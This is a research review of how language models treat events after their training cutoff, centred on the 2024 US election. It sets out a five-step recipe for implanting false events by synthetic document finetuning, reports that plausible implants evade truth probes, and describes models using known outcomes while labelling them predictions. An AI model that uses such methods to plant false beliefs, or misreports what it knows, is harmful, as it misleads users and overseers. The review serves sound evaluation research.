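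Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tried to get past such refusals in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025). They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight of the models had no access to search, and all of them came out before July 2024, so none could have learned the result in training. Many refused to predict the winner. But they would predict how all voters, and how the supporters of Harris, Trump and Biden separately, would answer exit-poll questions. (The researchers had started before Biden withdrew and kept him in.) If x is a list of predicted percentages for each possible answer, a consistent model should satisfy

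x(all voters) = b₁ x(Harris voters) + b₂ x(Trump voters) + b₃ x(Biden voters)

where the b values are each candidate's share of the vote, as the model implies it. The researchers solved for these shares. Some exit-poll questions implied a Harris win and others a Trump win, even for the same model. Some had no solution at all. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that fewer voters overall would expect life to be better for the next generation than in any of the three groups of supporters. So at least in these tests, the refusals didn't hide a settled forecast.

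An outdated answer is one that used to be true. In the hour after Biden announced his withdrawal, almost all the popular chatbots in a press test either declined to say whether he had dropped out or said he hadn't, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*. A writer for the technology site BGR got similar answers from ChatGPT over two days that month, including that Harris was not a contender for the nomination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still telling Cen and colleagues in August that Harris was not the Democratic nominee, although she had secured the nomination on 5 August. From 3 September, its typical answer was that nobody had confirmed Harris and Trump as the nominees, which was also outdated.

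A model can confidently give an answer that was never true, such as that Harris won. Pęzik and colleagues found that after its measured drop in September 2023, GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of questions and scored an average of 0.19 out of 2. Any credit is worth at least one point, so at most 19 percent of the questions can have earned credit. The model therefore gave entirely wrong answers to at least 49 percent. The small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 percent of questions after its drop, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent after its last one.

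Further training can also make a model guess where it previously declined to answer. Pęzik and colleagues compared a small Mistral model with a Polish version that other developers had trained further. The original answered only 15 of the questions about 2025, all incorrectly. The Polish version attempted far more, and 81 percent of its answers to 252 questions about the period after its cutoff scored zero. A user who asked both models about the election might get "I don't know" from the original and an invented winner from the Polish version, even if the result was in neither model's training data.

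### Why a model assumes the wrong date

In 2025 a user asked ChatGPT whether there had been a US presidential election the week before. It said yes and gave the date of the 2023 elections, 7 November. It added that there had been no presidential election that year and that the next one would be on 5 November 2024, a date that had already passed.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can only get today's date from its context. If the context doesn't give a date, a model asked about "last week" answers as people writing near the end of its training data would have. The user thought the model was probably a version of GPT-4. If it was GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, one would expect it to place the present in November 2023. It could know the date of that month's elections without having read any report of them, because American election dates are set years in advance.

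Searching the web doesn't always keep a model from misjudging the current date. In September 2024, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro that Cen and colleagues had connected to Google Search wrote that the election was "still a long way off". It also named Harris as a candidate, so it had found recent news.

Models also misstate their own cutoffs, and most of the wrong dates in the table are too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, nearly three years before its stated cutoff. That is the correct date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT. Many people posted ChatGPT's answers online in 2023, and later models may have learned the date from those posts, though nobody seems to have tested this. A model that places its cutoff in 2021 may treat the 2024 election as still years away, even if its training data include the result.

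A date in the prompt can change the answer, as Paleka and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Asked when Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. With a system prompt that gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November in San Francisco. Perhaps the weights held facts from after October 2023 and the false cutoff made the model use them. But the press had already discussed a November meeting in October, so the model may have guessed the date, and Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have proved a leak. (Anthropic has reportedly put the new president's name in the system prompt of its Claude chatbot.)

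### Telling a model to forget the result

The reverse test starts with a model that has learned an outcome and tells it to answer as if it hadn't. Researchers would like this to work because it would let them test forecasting on past events, without waiting years for new ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried it on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the questions, 201 had been settled before the earliest of the nine stated cutoffs, in April 2024, and about 275 after the latest, in January 2025. (The presidential election falls between the two dates, so a question about its winner would be in neither group.)

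The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023 and to give the probability p of a "yes". They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who gave Trump a 90 percent chance of winning in 2024 would score 0.01. If the instruction worked, models would do about as well on the older questions, whose answers they had probably read, as on the newer ones, whose answers they couldn't have read.

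The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to set aside what they knew closed 48 percent of the gap between the two groups, ranging from 91 percent on business questions to 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events more deeply, which makes them harder to set aside. If so, a presidential election would be among the hardest cases.

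The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. When they were asked to reason step by step, a check found that over 98 percent of their explanations contained no fact from after the pretended date. The three models trained most heavily to reason this way were slightly less likely than the other six to include such facts, yet their gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score). A model could explain that a presidential race is close and that inflation hurts incumbents' parties, without citing any later fact, and still give a suspiciously good forecast.

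Harder questions probably don't fully explain why the models scored differently on the older and newer sets. Metaculus's human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a much smaller difference than the models showed. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, the period of the election. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136, which Li and colleagues attribute to its later cutoff, around the end of the year. On questions that came after both cutoffs, the two models scored about the same.

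That comparison is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek's cutoff is uncertain. Qian and colleagues state that the company has not published one for this model, and they estimated from a test on financial facts that its knowledge ends in the same quarter as GPT-5's. However, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's forecasts got sharply worse in early 2025, which supports the later date, and a model could well learn about major events of late 2024 without learning the exchange rates from those months. Even if the later date is right, later training data also includes more background to a question, such as the final polls, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that background from the effect of having the answer in the data.

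Qian and colleagues' own experiment measures the leak more directly. They used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, a model chose from answers that paired a value with either "I already know the outcome" or "I do not know the outcome". The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, made up of 1,007 figures that a model couldn't get right just by repeating last month's and 333 interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78 percent of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight. A model that always answered "unchanged" would then score only a third on the decisions. Guessing would score about 27 percent overall. The researchers asked each question once without a date and once after telling the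 model to assume that it was the end of the previous month.

| Model | Chose "I already know": no date | With a past date | Accuracy: no date | With a past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

When given the past date, GPT-5 labelled almost everything a prediction but was still right three times out of four. It "predicted" Intel's closing share price for January 2021 exactly, at $55.51. About 82 percent of its supposed predictions for the period covered by its training data were correct, compared with 39 percent of its answers about later dates. DeepSeek's labels moved in the opposite direction, but neither model's accuracy changed much.

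A test can only detect a leak if the model has learned the fact. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore first asked each model the questions with no date restriction and kept only those it answered correctly. They then told the model to pretend it was a week, a month or a year before the event. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still leaked later facts, even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. Leaks were more common when the pretended date was close to the event. But some of the questions give away the event they ask about. One tells the model that it is January 2012 and asks for the exact date on which the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground.

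Changing only the date in a prompt can also expose a leak. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the same economic figures twice, with the same instruction to ignore anything after a certain day. The first prompt gave the figures' true date as today's date, and the second gave a date long after the model's release. A model that used only the figures should have produced the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

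In the experiment on economic facts, the prompts didn't give the answer and told the models not to use search, so the correct values must have come from the weights. An instruction to answer as of a past date changes only the context, so the weights still hold the outcome. These results don't show where in the weights the fact is stored, or that the model represents it as something that happened. GPT-5 labeled the same value "known" or "predicted" depending on the date in the prompt, so the label is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

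The same problem would affect a test on the election. Suppose someone tells a model trained on data into 2025 that it is 4 November 2024 and asks who will win. If it gives Trump a 60 percent chance, nobody can tell from the answer whether the model relied on polls or on the result, since a reasonable forecaster could have said the same. A prediction that Trump would receive 77,284,118 votes would be much stronger evidence that the model used the result, because no poll could have supported a figure that exact.

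## Can a model tell real from invented events after its cutoff?

A model whose training data end in September 2024 has not seen the election result. Suppose someone gives it "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" and "Kamala Harris won the 2024 US presidential election", with no search tool and no other text. It may detect that its training data report neither event, and it can judge which is more likely. It can't tell which one happened, because it could have had the same weights and received the same prompts if Harris had won.

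A model can still score above chance by judging which events are likely. On a single matched pair, as with the election, the best it can do is pick the event that its training data make more probable. Over many pairs, the highest accuracy it can expect is the average probability of the more likely event. If the two events are equally likely in half the pairs and the odds are 70 to 30 in the rest, that average is 60 percent. So a model could score 60 percent on news from after its cutoff even if nothing inside it marks real events as real.

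### What activations record about newness

Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether activations also record when in training a model learned about a name. They further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on six datasets in turn, going through each one five times. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and where they lived. Each person appeared in only one dataset, under a random string such as "sjdhf", so the model couldn't use what it had already learned about them. The researchers then asked the model about each string in a form not used in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and saved its activations.

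They averaged the activations for each dataset, which gave six averages, c₁ to c₆. As with the simplest truth probe, the difference between two averages gives a direction:

v = c₁ − c₆

The researchers used the mean of several such differences, from two training runs. The six averages lay along this direction in the order of training. Four runs with different strings gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction existed in the model before the researchers trained it further.

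A logistic regression probe separated strings in the first dataset from strings in the sixth with over 90 percent accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted the probe on 80 percent of the strings and tested it on the rest, which the model had already been trained on. Neighbouring datasets were harder to separate. The researchers also took a version of the model trained on two datasets, one after the other, and trained it further to say which one a string came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the strings left out of this extra training.

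The signal remained after another 30 training passes through all six datasets mixed together. Newly fitted probes still separated the first dataset from the sixth with about 63 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 60.

The direction mainly seems to reflect how recently the model trained on something. Training the model again on an earlier dataset moved that dataset's average to the most recent end. Training for 15 passes through a dataset instead of five also pushed its average further that way. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because the signal survived the mixed training, in which all six datasets were equally recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the exact interpretation open. They balanced the datasets on 13 statistics, including the size of the activations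 and measures of the model's confidence, but these explained little of the probes' accuracy at most positions in the text.

In copies of the model saved between stages, the axis ran from datasets the model had not yet trained on, through older ones, to the latest. In the later copies, this axis no longer separated the first dataset from the unseen ones. A second axis, built from the difference between seen and unseen datasets, separated them and still put the stages in order.

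Such a signal reflects what the model has seen, so it can't separate real events from invented ones when the model has seen neither. Before the sixth stage, a string from the sixth dataset was as new to the model as one the researchers never used. A real court ruling from next year and a made-up one would also both fall at the "never seen" end.

The election poses a further problem because the names "Trump" and "Harris" are old and only the result is new. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a similar test, in which both training stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them. Probes could identify which stage contained a particular question only about 60 percent of the time, and mixed training erased the signal completely.

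Training order also differs from historical order, because developers usually shuffle documents from different years together in the main stage of training. A signal of how recently the model learned something in that stage would therefore be a poor guide to an event's date. Such a signal is more of a concern for truth probes. If an experimenter implants false facts in a late stage and compares them with true facts from the main stage, a probe may separate the two by how recently the model learned them and appear to detect truth.

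Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on activations separated past events from future ones with 90 percent accuracy. However, such a probe classifies both an event that later happened and an invented one as "future."

A model can also judge a claim about an event it has no record of, sometimes with confidence. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check on a model that was to evaluate false claims. Asked about 20 events, the model placed eight after its cutoff, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and rated its confidence 1 out of 5. The researchers then classified the model's basis for judging 800 machine-written false claims. It had no basis for 398 of them, with a mean confidence of 2.31, and relied on general knowledge for 370, with a mean of 4.36. It had no basis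 for between 55 and 63 percent of the claims about the Olympics and the bridge, compared with 17 percent for the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos, a meeting that had attracted conspiracy theories for years.

Asking a model whether it knows an outcome works less well, because the labels in Qian and colleagues' test were unreliable even when the prompt didn't include a past date. Among the facts GPT-5 labelled unknown, it was right about 75 percent of those from its training period and 33 percent of later ones.

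### News stories with the facts changed

*Real-time Fake News from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) comes closest to providing a large set of matched pairs of real and false stories from after a cutoff. The researchers collected 431 NBC News stories from 1 to 13 March 2024, after the cutoffs of the models they tested. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each story with believable factual errors while keeping more than 60 percent of the words. In each round, GPT-4o produced eight versions, and a check removed any that didn't contradict the original. A detector with access to other news articles rated the rest, and the most plausible version went into the next round with the detector's reasons for doubting it. After six rounds, the researchers read every pair and discarded 29, leaving 402 real stories and 402 false ones. People with access to Google judged a sample of 100 stories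 from the final round with 99 percent accuracy.

The researchers told each model the date and that the story was new to it, then asked it to rate the story's plausibility from 1 to 10. The table gives the AUROC for separating real stories from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "First" is the plain rewrite and "last" is the final round.

| Model | No search, first | No search, last | Google, first | Google, last |
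|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.503 | 0.782 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4o | 0.585 | 0.488 | 0.931 | 0.861 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.570 | 0.507 | 0.841 | 0.766 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.586 | 0.516 | 0.826 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.605 | 0.540 | 0.931 | 0.866 |

Without search, the models did slightly better than guessing on the plain rewrites and little or no better on those from the last round. This would be expected if they could judge only plausibility, because each round kept the most plausible-looking versions. GPT-4o's performance dropped the most, perhaps because it was also the detector that chose which versions to keep. With search results, the same models could tell the real stories from the changed ones fairly well even in the last round, because other outlets had reported the real events but not the changed versions.

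Chen and colleagues had their detectors rate "plausibility" because asking about "factuality" gave worse results on recent events, although it gave better results on past ones. This may mean that models can use memory when asked what is factual, and that the question doesn't help when they have no memory of the event.

Newer models still have trouble. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that forecast share prices and other outcomes from recent news. They first asked the models about roughly 20 dated events of 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. They then built 195 sets of five news passages. Four passages in each set were genuine, and a separate language model wrote the fifth about an invented event. They showed four of the models each passage alone, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

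| Model | Genuine news called fabricated | Invented news called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 100% |
| All four | 46% | 98% |

If half the passages in a list were real and half invented, about 68 percent of the ones these models flagged would be invented. The models flagged so much real news that a flag mostly meant the model couldn't confirm the passage. Zhang and Stadie similarly conclude that real new events and invented ones look alike to a model that can't check them.

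The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was invented, picking the right one in 94 percent of the sets, compared with 20 percent for guessing. (In the forecasting experiments the invented passage always came first, so this figure means little unless the researchers changed the order.) This need not contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because these were not matched pairs. The invented article reported a whole event aimed at one forecasting question, named no real journalist or outlet and, for shares, gave no price. A program that detects machine-written text placed about a third of the invented articles about shares outside the range of genuine news. When Zhang and Stadie instead altered one figure in a genuine article, which is much closer to a matched pair, the edited article got past a filter that used the same question.

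### Why some fake-news scores look better

Models score higher on other tests that use news from after a cutoff, but the false items in those tests differ from the real ones in many ways. In *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o classified 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025 with 74.5 percent accuracy, and a method that stages a debate between copies of the model reached 83.9 percent. Since 342 of the items were real, always answering "real" would have scored 57 percent. The items came from a Chinese website that debunks rumours, and rumours tend to differ from real news in topic and tone.

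Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that style can drive such scores. They tested models without search on 9,244 claims from PolitiFact, which mostly checks politicians, and 3,212 from Snopes, which checks popular rumours. On Snopes, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old claims but did worse on claims from near and after its cutoff. Adding Google results largely restored its performance. On PolitiFact, the models scored higher on later claims, and their scores kept rising past their cutoffs and release dates. Scores rose over the same years for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the researchers trained on the task. GPT-4o's plausibility ratings stayed about the same for true claims but fell for false ones. From reading examples, the researchers think false political claims have become more sensational and harder to tie to any record. A model can reject such claims without knowing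 anything about the events.

### What a model trained on text from before 1931 finds surprising

For most models, real events from after the cutoff cover only a year or two. Researchers can get decades of them by training on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They then measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times's "On This Day" feature. Their measure is bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English:

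bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token i, given all the tokens before it) / (length of the text in bytes)

Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The developers call this an early attempt to study how such a model predicts the future.

The test is good evidence that the model responds differently to later events, but not that it can distinguish real events from invented ones. It used only real events, and an invented event could easily have been less surprising to the model. For example, a false report that a senator died in 1935 would probably look more real on this measure than a true report of the 1969 moon landing, because only the false report uses words and situations that the model has processed thousands of times.

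*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with the team's own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. The test used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoffs of the historical models, but for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed about the same throughout and was slightly lower for recent decades. The rise is therefore not simply due to later descriptions being harder to predict. However, the scored text included the year, so some of the increase may come from the date, which is rare in old text whether the event is real or invented.

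Two other experiments suggest caution in using surprise over long periods. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840 and measures its surprise year by year in histories that cover events before and after that date. Surprise at the later years also rose in models without that cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test work. Style can also make surprise misleadingly low. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than guessing when the researchers scored answers by likelihood, because such models can assign modern wording a higher likelihood than authentic period wording. A fluent invention could receive a higher likelihood than a real report for the same reason.

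A model with a pre-1931 cutoff would suit a test much like the one on the 2024 election. Franklin Roosevelt defeated the sitting president, Herbert Hoover, in 1932, and text from before 1931 discusses both men. An experimenter could compare the model's surprise at "Roosevelt won the 1932 presidential election" with its surprise at the same sentence with Hoover's name. Unless the result had leaked into the training data, the model could at best make a sensible forecast. Leaks are common in models of this kind. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern introductions to old books and wrongly dated documents can carry such facts into the data. A leak would make the real result less surprising than the invented one,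 so an experimenter could mistake its effect for an ability to tell real events from invented ones.

Leaks seem to be rare across a broader range of events. Luo and colleagues asked historical models to explain events from the Wikipedia list. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and correct extra information for 34.5 percent of the 719 events before its cutoff and for almost none of the 1,025 later ones. When the year didn't have to be right, it succeeded on 53.3 percent of the earlier events and 0.9 percent of the later ones. The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library had catalogued by the year they began publication.

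### Cues that an identical description removes

Real reports contain names, figures and habits of style that can help a model even when it has no record of the event. Names help most when the model has something to recall. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked models whether 2,554 fact-checked claims, many of them from 2020, were true, first as written and then with placeholders instead of names. Qwen3-14B, whose training data cover those years, accepted 42 percent of the true claims with names and 13 percent without them. The probability it gave to "true" for the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Overall accuracy barely changed (71 percent against 68) because the model also rejected more of the false claims.

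Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text dates from 2017 or earlier, before 97.5 percent of the claims. Hiding the names raised the share of true claims it accepted from 39 to 69 percent, and its confidence shifted by about the same amount for false claims. Its accuracy of 61 percent with the names shown implies that it also accepted roughly 30 percent of the false claims. The true and false claims weren't matched for plausibility or wording, so those factors may explain some of the small difference between the two acceptance rates. Lu and Setiawan say that testing a modern model on claims from after its cutoff would require a dataset that doesn't exist yet.

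Names can still affect a model's judgement about a post-cutoff event, because the model learned about the people before its cutoff. A sentence that says Harris won California is more plausible than one that says Trump did, whatever the date. Balancing the names across pairs doesn't remove this advantage, because the true sentence is also the more plausible one in Texas, which Trump won.

Precision and style are easier to equalise, because both stories can have equally exact figures, the same outlet's layout and the same routine sentences about turnout. A rewrite that changes a few words keeps most of these cues, which is probably why it is much harder to detect than a wholly invented article.

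Changing one fact in a real report can create a new cue that the report is false, because the changed fact may conflict with the rest of the story. If an experimenter changes only the winner's name in a report of Trump's victory, the edited report has Harris winning while the crowd at Trump's party cheers and the Democrats ask what went wrong. A model could notice that conflict without any record of the election. If the experimenter changes those details too, a model with a September 2024 cutoff can judge only by how likely each result looked beforehand, so it will prefer the false story whenever the true result seemed less likely.

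## Can an invented event be trained into a model so that it looks real?

Training can largely make an invented event look real to a model, provided the event is plausible. Researchers have trained models on thousands of machine-written documents that report a false event. Afterwards the models repeated the event, reasoned from it and defended it when challenged. Some of the most plausible inventions even passed a probe built to detect them. Nobody appears to have implanted a Harris victory this way, but one of the false events was a reversed result in another American vote, which makes this work the closest existing experiment to the 2024 election test.

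### How researchers implant a false event

The method is synthetic document finetuning, where finetuning means further training of a finished model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted an earlier recipe from Anthropic. Their version has five steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. It includes background, reasons and consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the description might explain why a year still has the same length.
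2. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. The language model criticises and revises each document, so that it supports the claim more directly and agrees with the description.
4. The researchers put a short marker at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finetuned model brings up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
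5. They train the model to predict the next token in all this text, as in its original training. The marker itself doesn't count towards the model's error, so the model learns what the documents contain without learning to produce the marker.

Each false claim had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to write. Models usually began to state the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most.

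The variety of the training documents mattered a lot. When the researchers replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the claim much less in related tasks. The models accepted the claim about equally whether Claude rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, made-up ones, or none at all.

### Twenty-four false facts

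Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Expert knowledge |
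| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution | Reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, an uprising against Bashar al-Assad in Syria failed | Nothing in the training data |

The Kansas example is the closest to "Harris won" because it reverses the result of an official vote count. Voters there rejected the amendment, but in the implanted version it passes by 52 percent to 48 and immediately triggers a ban on abortion after six weeks.

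The researchers compared the finetuned models with three others: the unmodified Llama, Llama with a system prompt that asserted the false fact, and Llama edited with AlphaEdit, a method that changes the weights linking one thing to another, such as cake baking to 350°F. For the system prompt, they had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and kept the best.

### Using a false fact and defending it

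Asking a model to repeat a claim is a weak test, because the model could have learned only the sentence. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the models tasks in which the claim was relevant but not mentioned. A model taught the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the claim, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

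The finetuned models and the models with a false system prompt generally used the false facts in these tasks, but did worse on the egregious ones. AlphaEdit largely failed. The finetuned models also gave the false version when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the documents were in English.

The finetuned models mostly kept to their answers when challenged, while the prompted models often gave theirs up. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense. In another, Claude argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

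In the published Kansas conversations, the finetuned model defended the 52–48 result to the end and explained away each objection. The prompted model began just as firmly but finally conceded that its story was "indeed problematic". Claude's objections were mostly about logic, for instance that such a narrow win could hardly justify such sweeping legal changes. Pasting in the official count would be a different kind of challenge.

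Whether a model treated a false fact as true also depended on the question. The model finetuned on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on six of the false facts. Letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently make it less likely to accept them, and it switched between accepting and rejecting a fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

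Training instilled the false facts in larger models as readily as in smaller ones, or more readily, across several model families from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### When the true event is harder to accept

For events after the training cutoff, untouched Llama often preferred the false version, even with no false documents and no false prompt. Slocum and colleagues explain that they had chosen newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the versions in which nothing happened were more plausible.

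Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, for example, after he had held power through more than a decade of civil war. Someone who had read only text from before 2024 would reasonably expect another uprising to fail, and so might a model trained only on that text.

Finetuning therefore explains few of the false answers about such events, since the untouched model already gave many of them. The more telling change was in how often the models answered. When asked open questions about the after-cutoff events, the untouched model declined about half the time, saying the event came after its training data, while the finetuned models declined about 20 percent of the time. The published scores cover only the answers that models gave. If, to use made-up figures, 80 percent of the untouched model's answers and 90 percent of a finetuned model's answers supported the false version, those would be 40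 percent and 72 percent of all replies.

One entry in the paper's list of false facts raises a small doubt about this class. It says that Minnesota lawmakers were shot in June 2025, which is true. The documents presumably taught a false version, and the list may give the true one by mistake, but the Assad example is a safer guide to how the class worked.

### Probes that researchers fit to catch implants

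Slocum and colleagues then examined activations, using two kinds of truth probe. They fitted the standard probe on 200 statements that assign a named thing to the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or an artist. None of these statements had anything to do with the implanted facts. The researchers then took two-choice questions about each fact and had the probe classify both answers. An error meant that the probe got the pair exactly backwards:

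error rate = (questions where the false answer reads as true and the real answer reads as false) / (all questions)

On the Kansas vote, an error would mean that the probe marked "removed the protections" as true and "kept the protections" as false. The error rate was high for most implanted facts, whether the researchers used finetuning or a false system prompt. The probe tended to avoid this error only on the most egregious facts.

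The standard probe, however, learns from ordinary statements about airlines, so it could miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers therefore built a stricter, adversarial probe, which learns from implanted falsehoods other than the one being tested and is designed to find any such difference.

They finetuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and collected 20 more facts that they did not implant. They fitted a linear probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. If the probe detects a false fact it was not fitted on, implanted falsehoods must have something in common inside the model.

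The 20 true facts are an essential control. Without them, the probe could identify the false facts just by how recently the model had learned them, using the trace Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

The adversarial probes caught most of the false facts, including the egregious and subtle ones. They missed all the after-cutoff events and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the most plausible implants are "linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge", meaning no single direction in the activations separates them from true statements. When they removed the true implanted facts, so that the probe could also use signs of synthetic text, it caught more of the before-cutoff events but still missed the after-cutoff ones.

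The result for events after the cutoff is expected, because the false documents were the model's only source about them. The result for earlier events is more surprising, because real reports of them existed before the cutoff. But some of these events were obscure, such as the supposed extinction of Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia. A model of this size may have learned little about them that contradicted the false documents.

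The probes are also linear, so a more complex classifier might find a difference they miss. The researchers ran this test on one small model. They justify using a small model by pointing to the tests on models of different sizes, but those tests measured answers, not activations.

### Training text labelled as false

Real training data often include statements that a claim is untrue. To test whether such statements protect a model, Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every synthetic document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, a longer notice listed which parts were false. A third attributed the document to a place called "Makebelievistan".

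These notices weakened the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the subtle and before-cutoff ones. The test did not include after-cutoff events. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false. But each document still trained the model to predict a long text in which the false claim was true, and a sentence at the top did little to change what the model learned from the rest.

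A label did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the prompt, the model no longer stated the false facts. They suggest that it had learned to play a role when told to, so the training did not change what it says in its normal role. With the same instruction at the top of documents, the model learned the false facts less strongly but still learned them.

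Ordinary training data also contains invented election results. A short story in which Harris wins treats her victory as a fact from start to finish, and the word "fiction" on the cover may be as weak as the notices in this experiment. A fact-check of the claim that Trump won in 2020 is different, since it argues against the claim throughout. The tests with notices cover only the first situation, and they repeat the invented event far more than ordinary data would, because nobody writes 40,000 documents that all agree on the details of one fictional victory.

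### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every false fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with a single one, which would teach a model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its system prompt like something it had learned in its original training.

The researchers began with about 10,000 false facts, each with a true counterpart. They had language models write hundreds of documents for each false fact, put the fact in the tag before each document, and trained the model to predict the document. So that the model wouldn't treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, they added documents about true facts. They also added ordinary requests with an empty tag, no tag or an irrelevant fact. Most of their results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters.

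The tests used false facts that the model had never trained on. A response counted as a success if it followed the fact without naming the prompt as its source. Before training on false facts, the model succeeded on 9 percent of simple questions, because when it followed a fact it nearly always named the prompt as the source. The success rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 false facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

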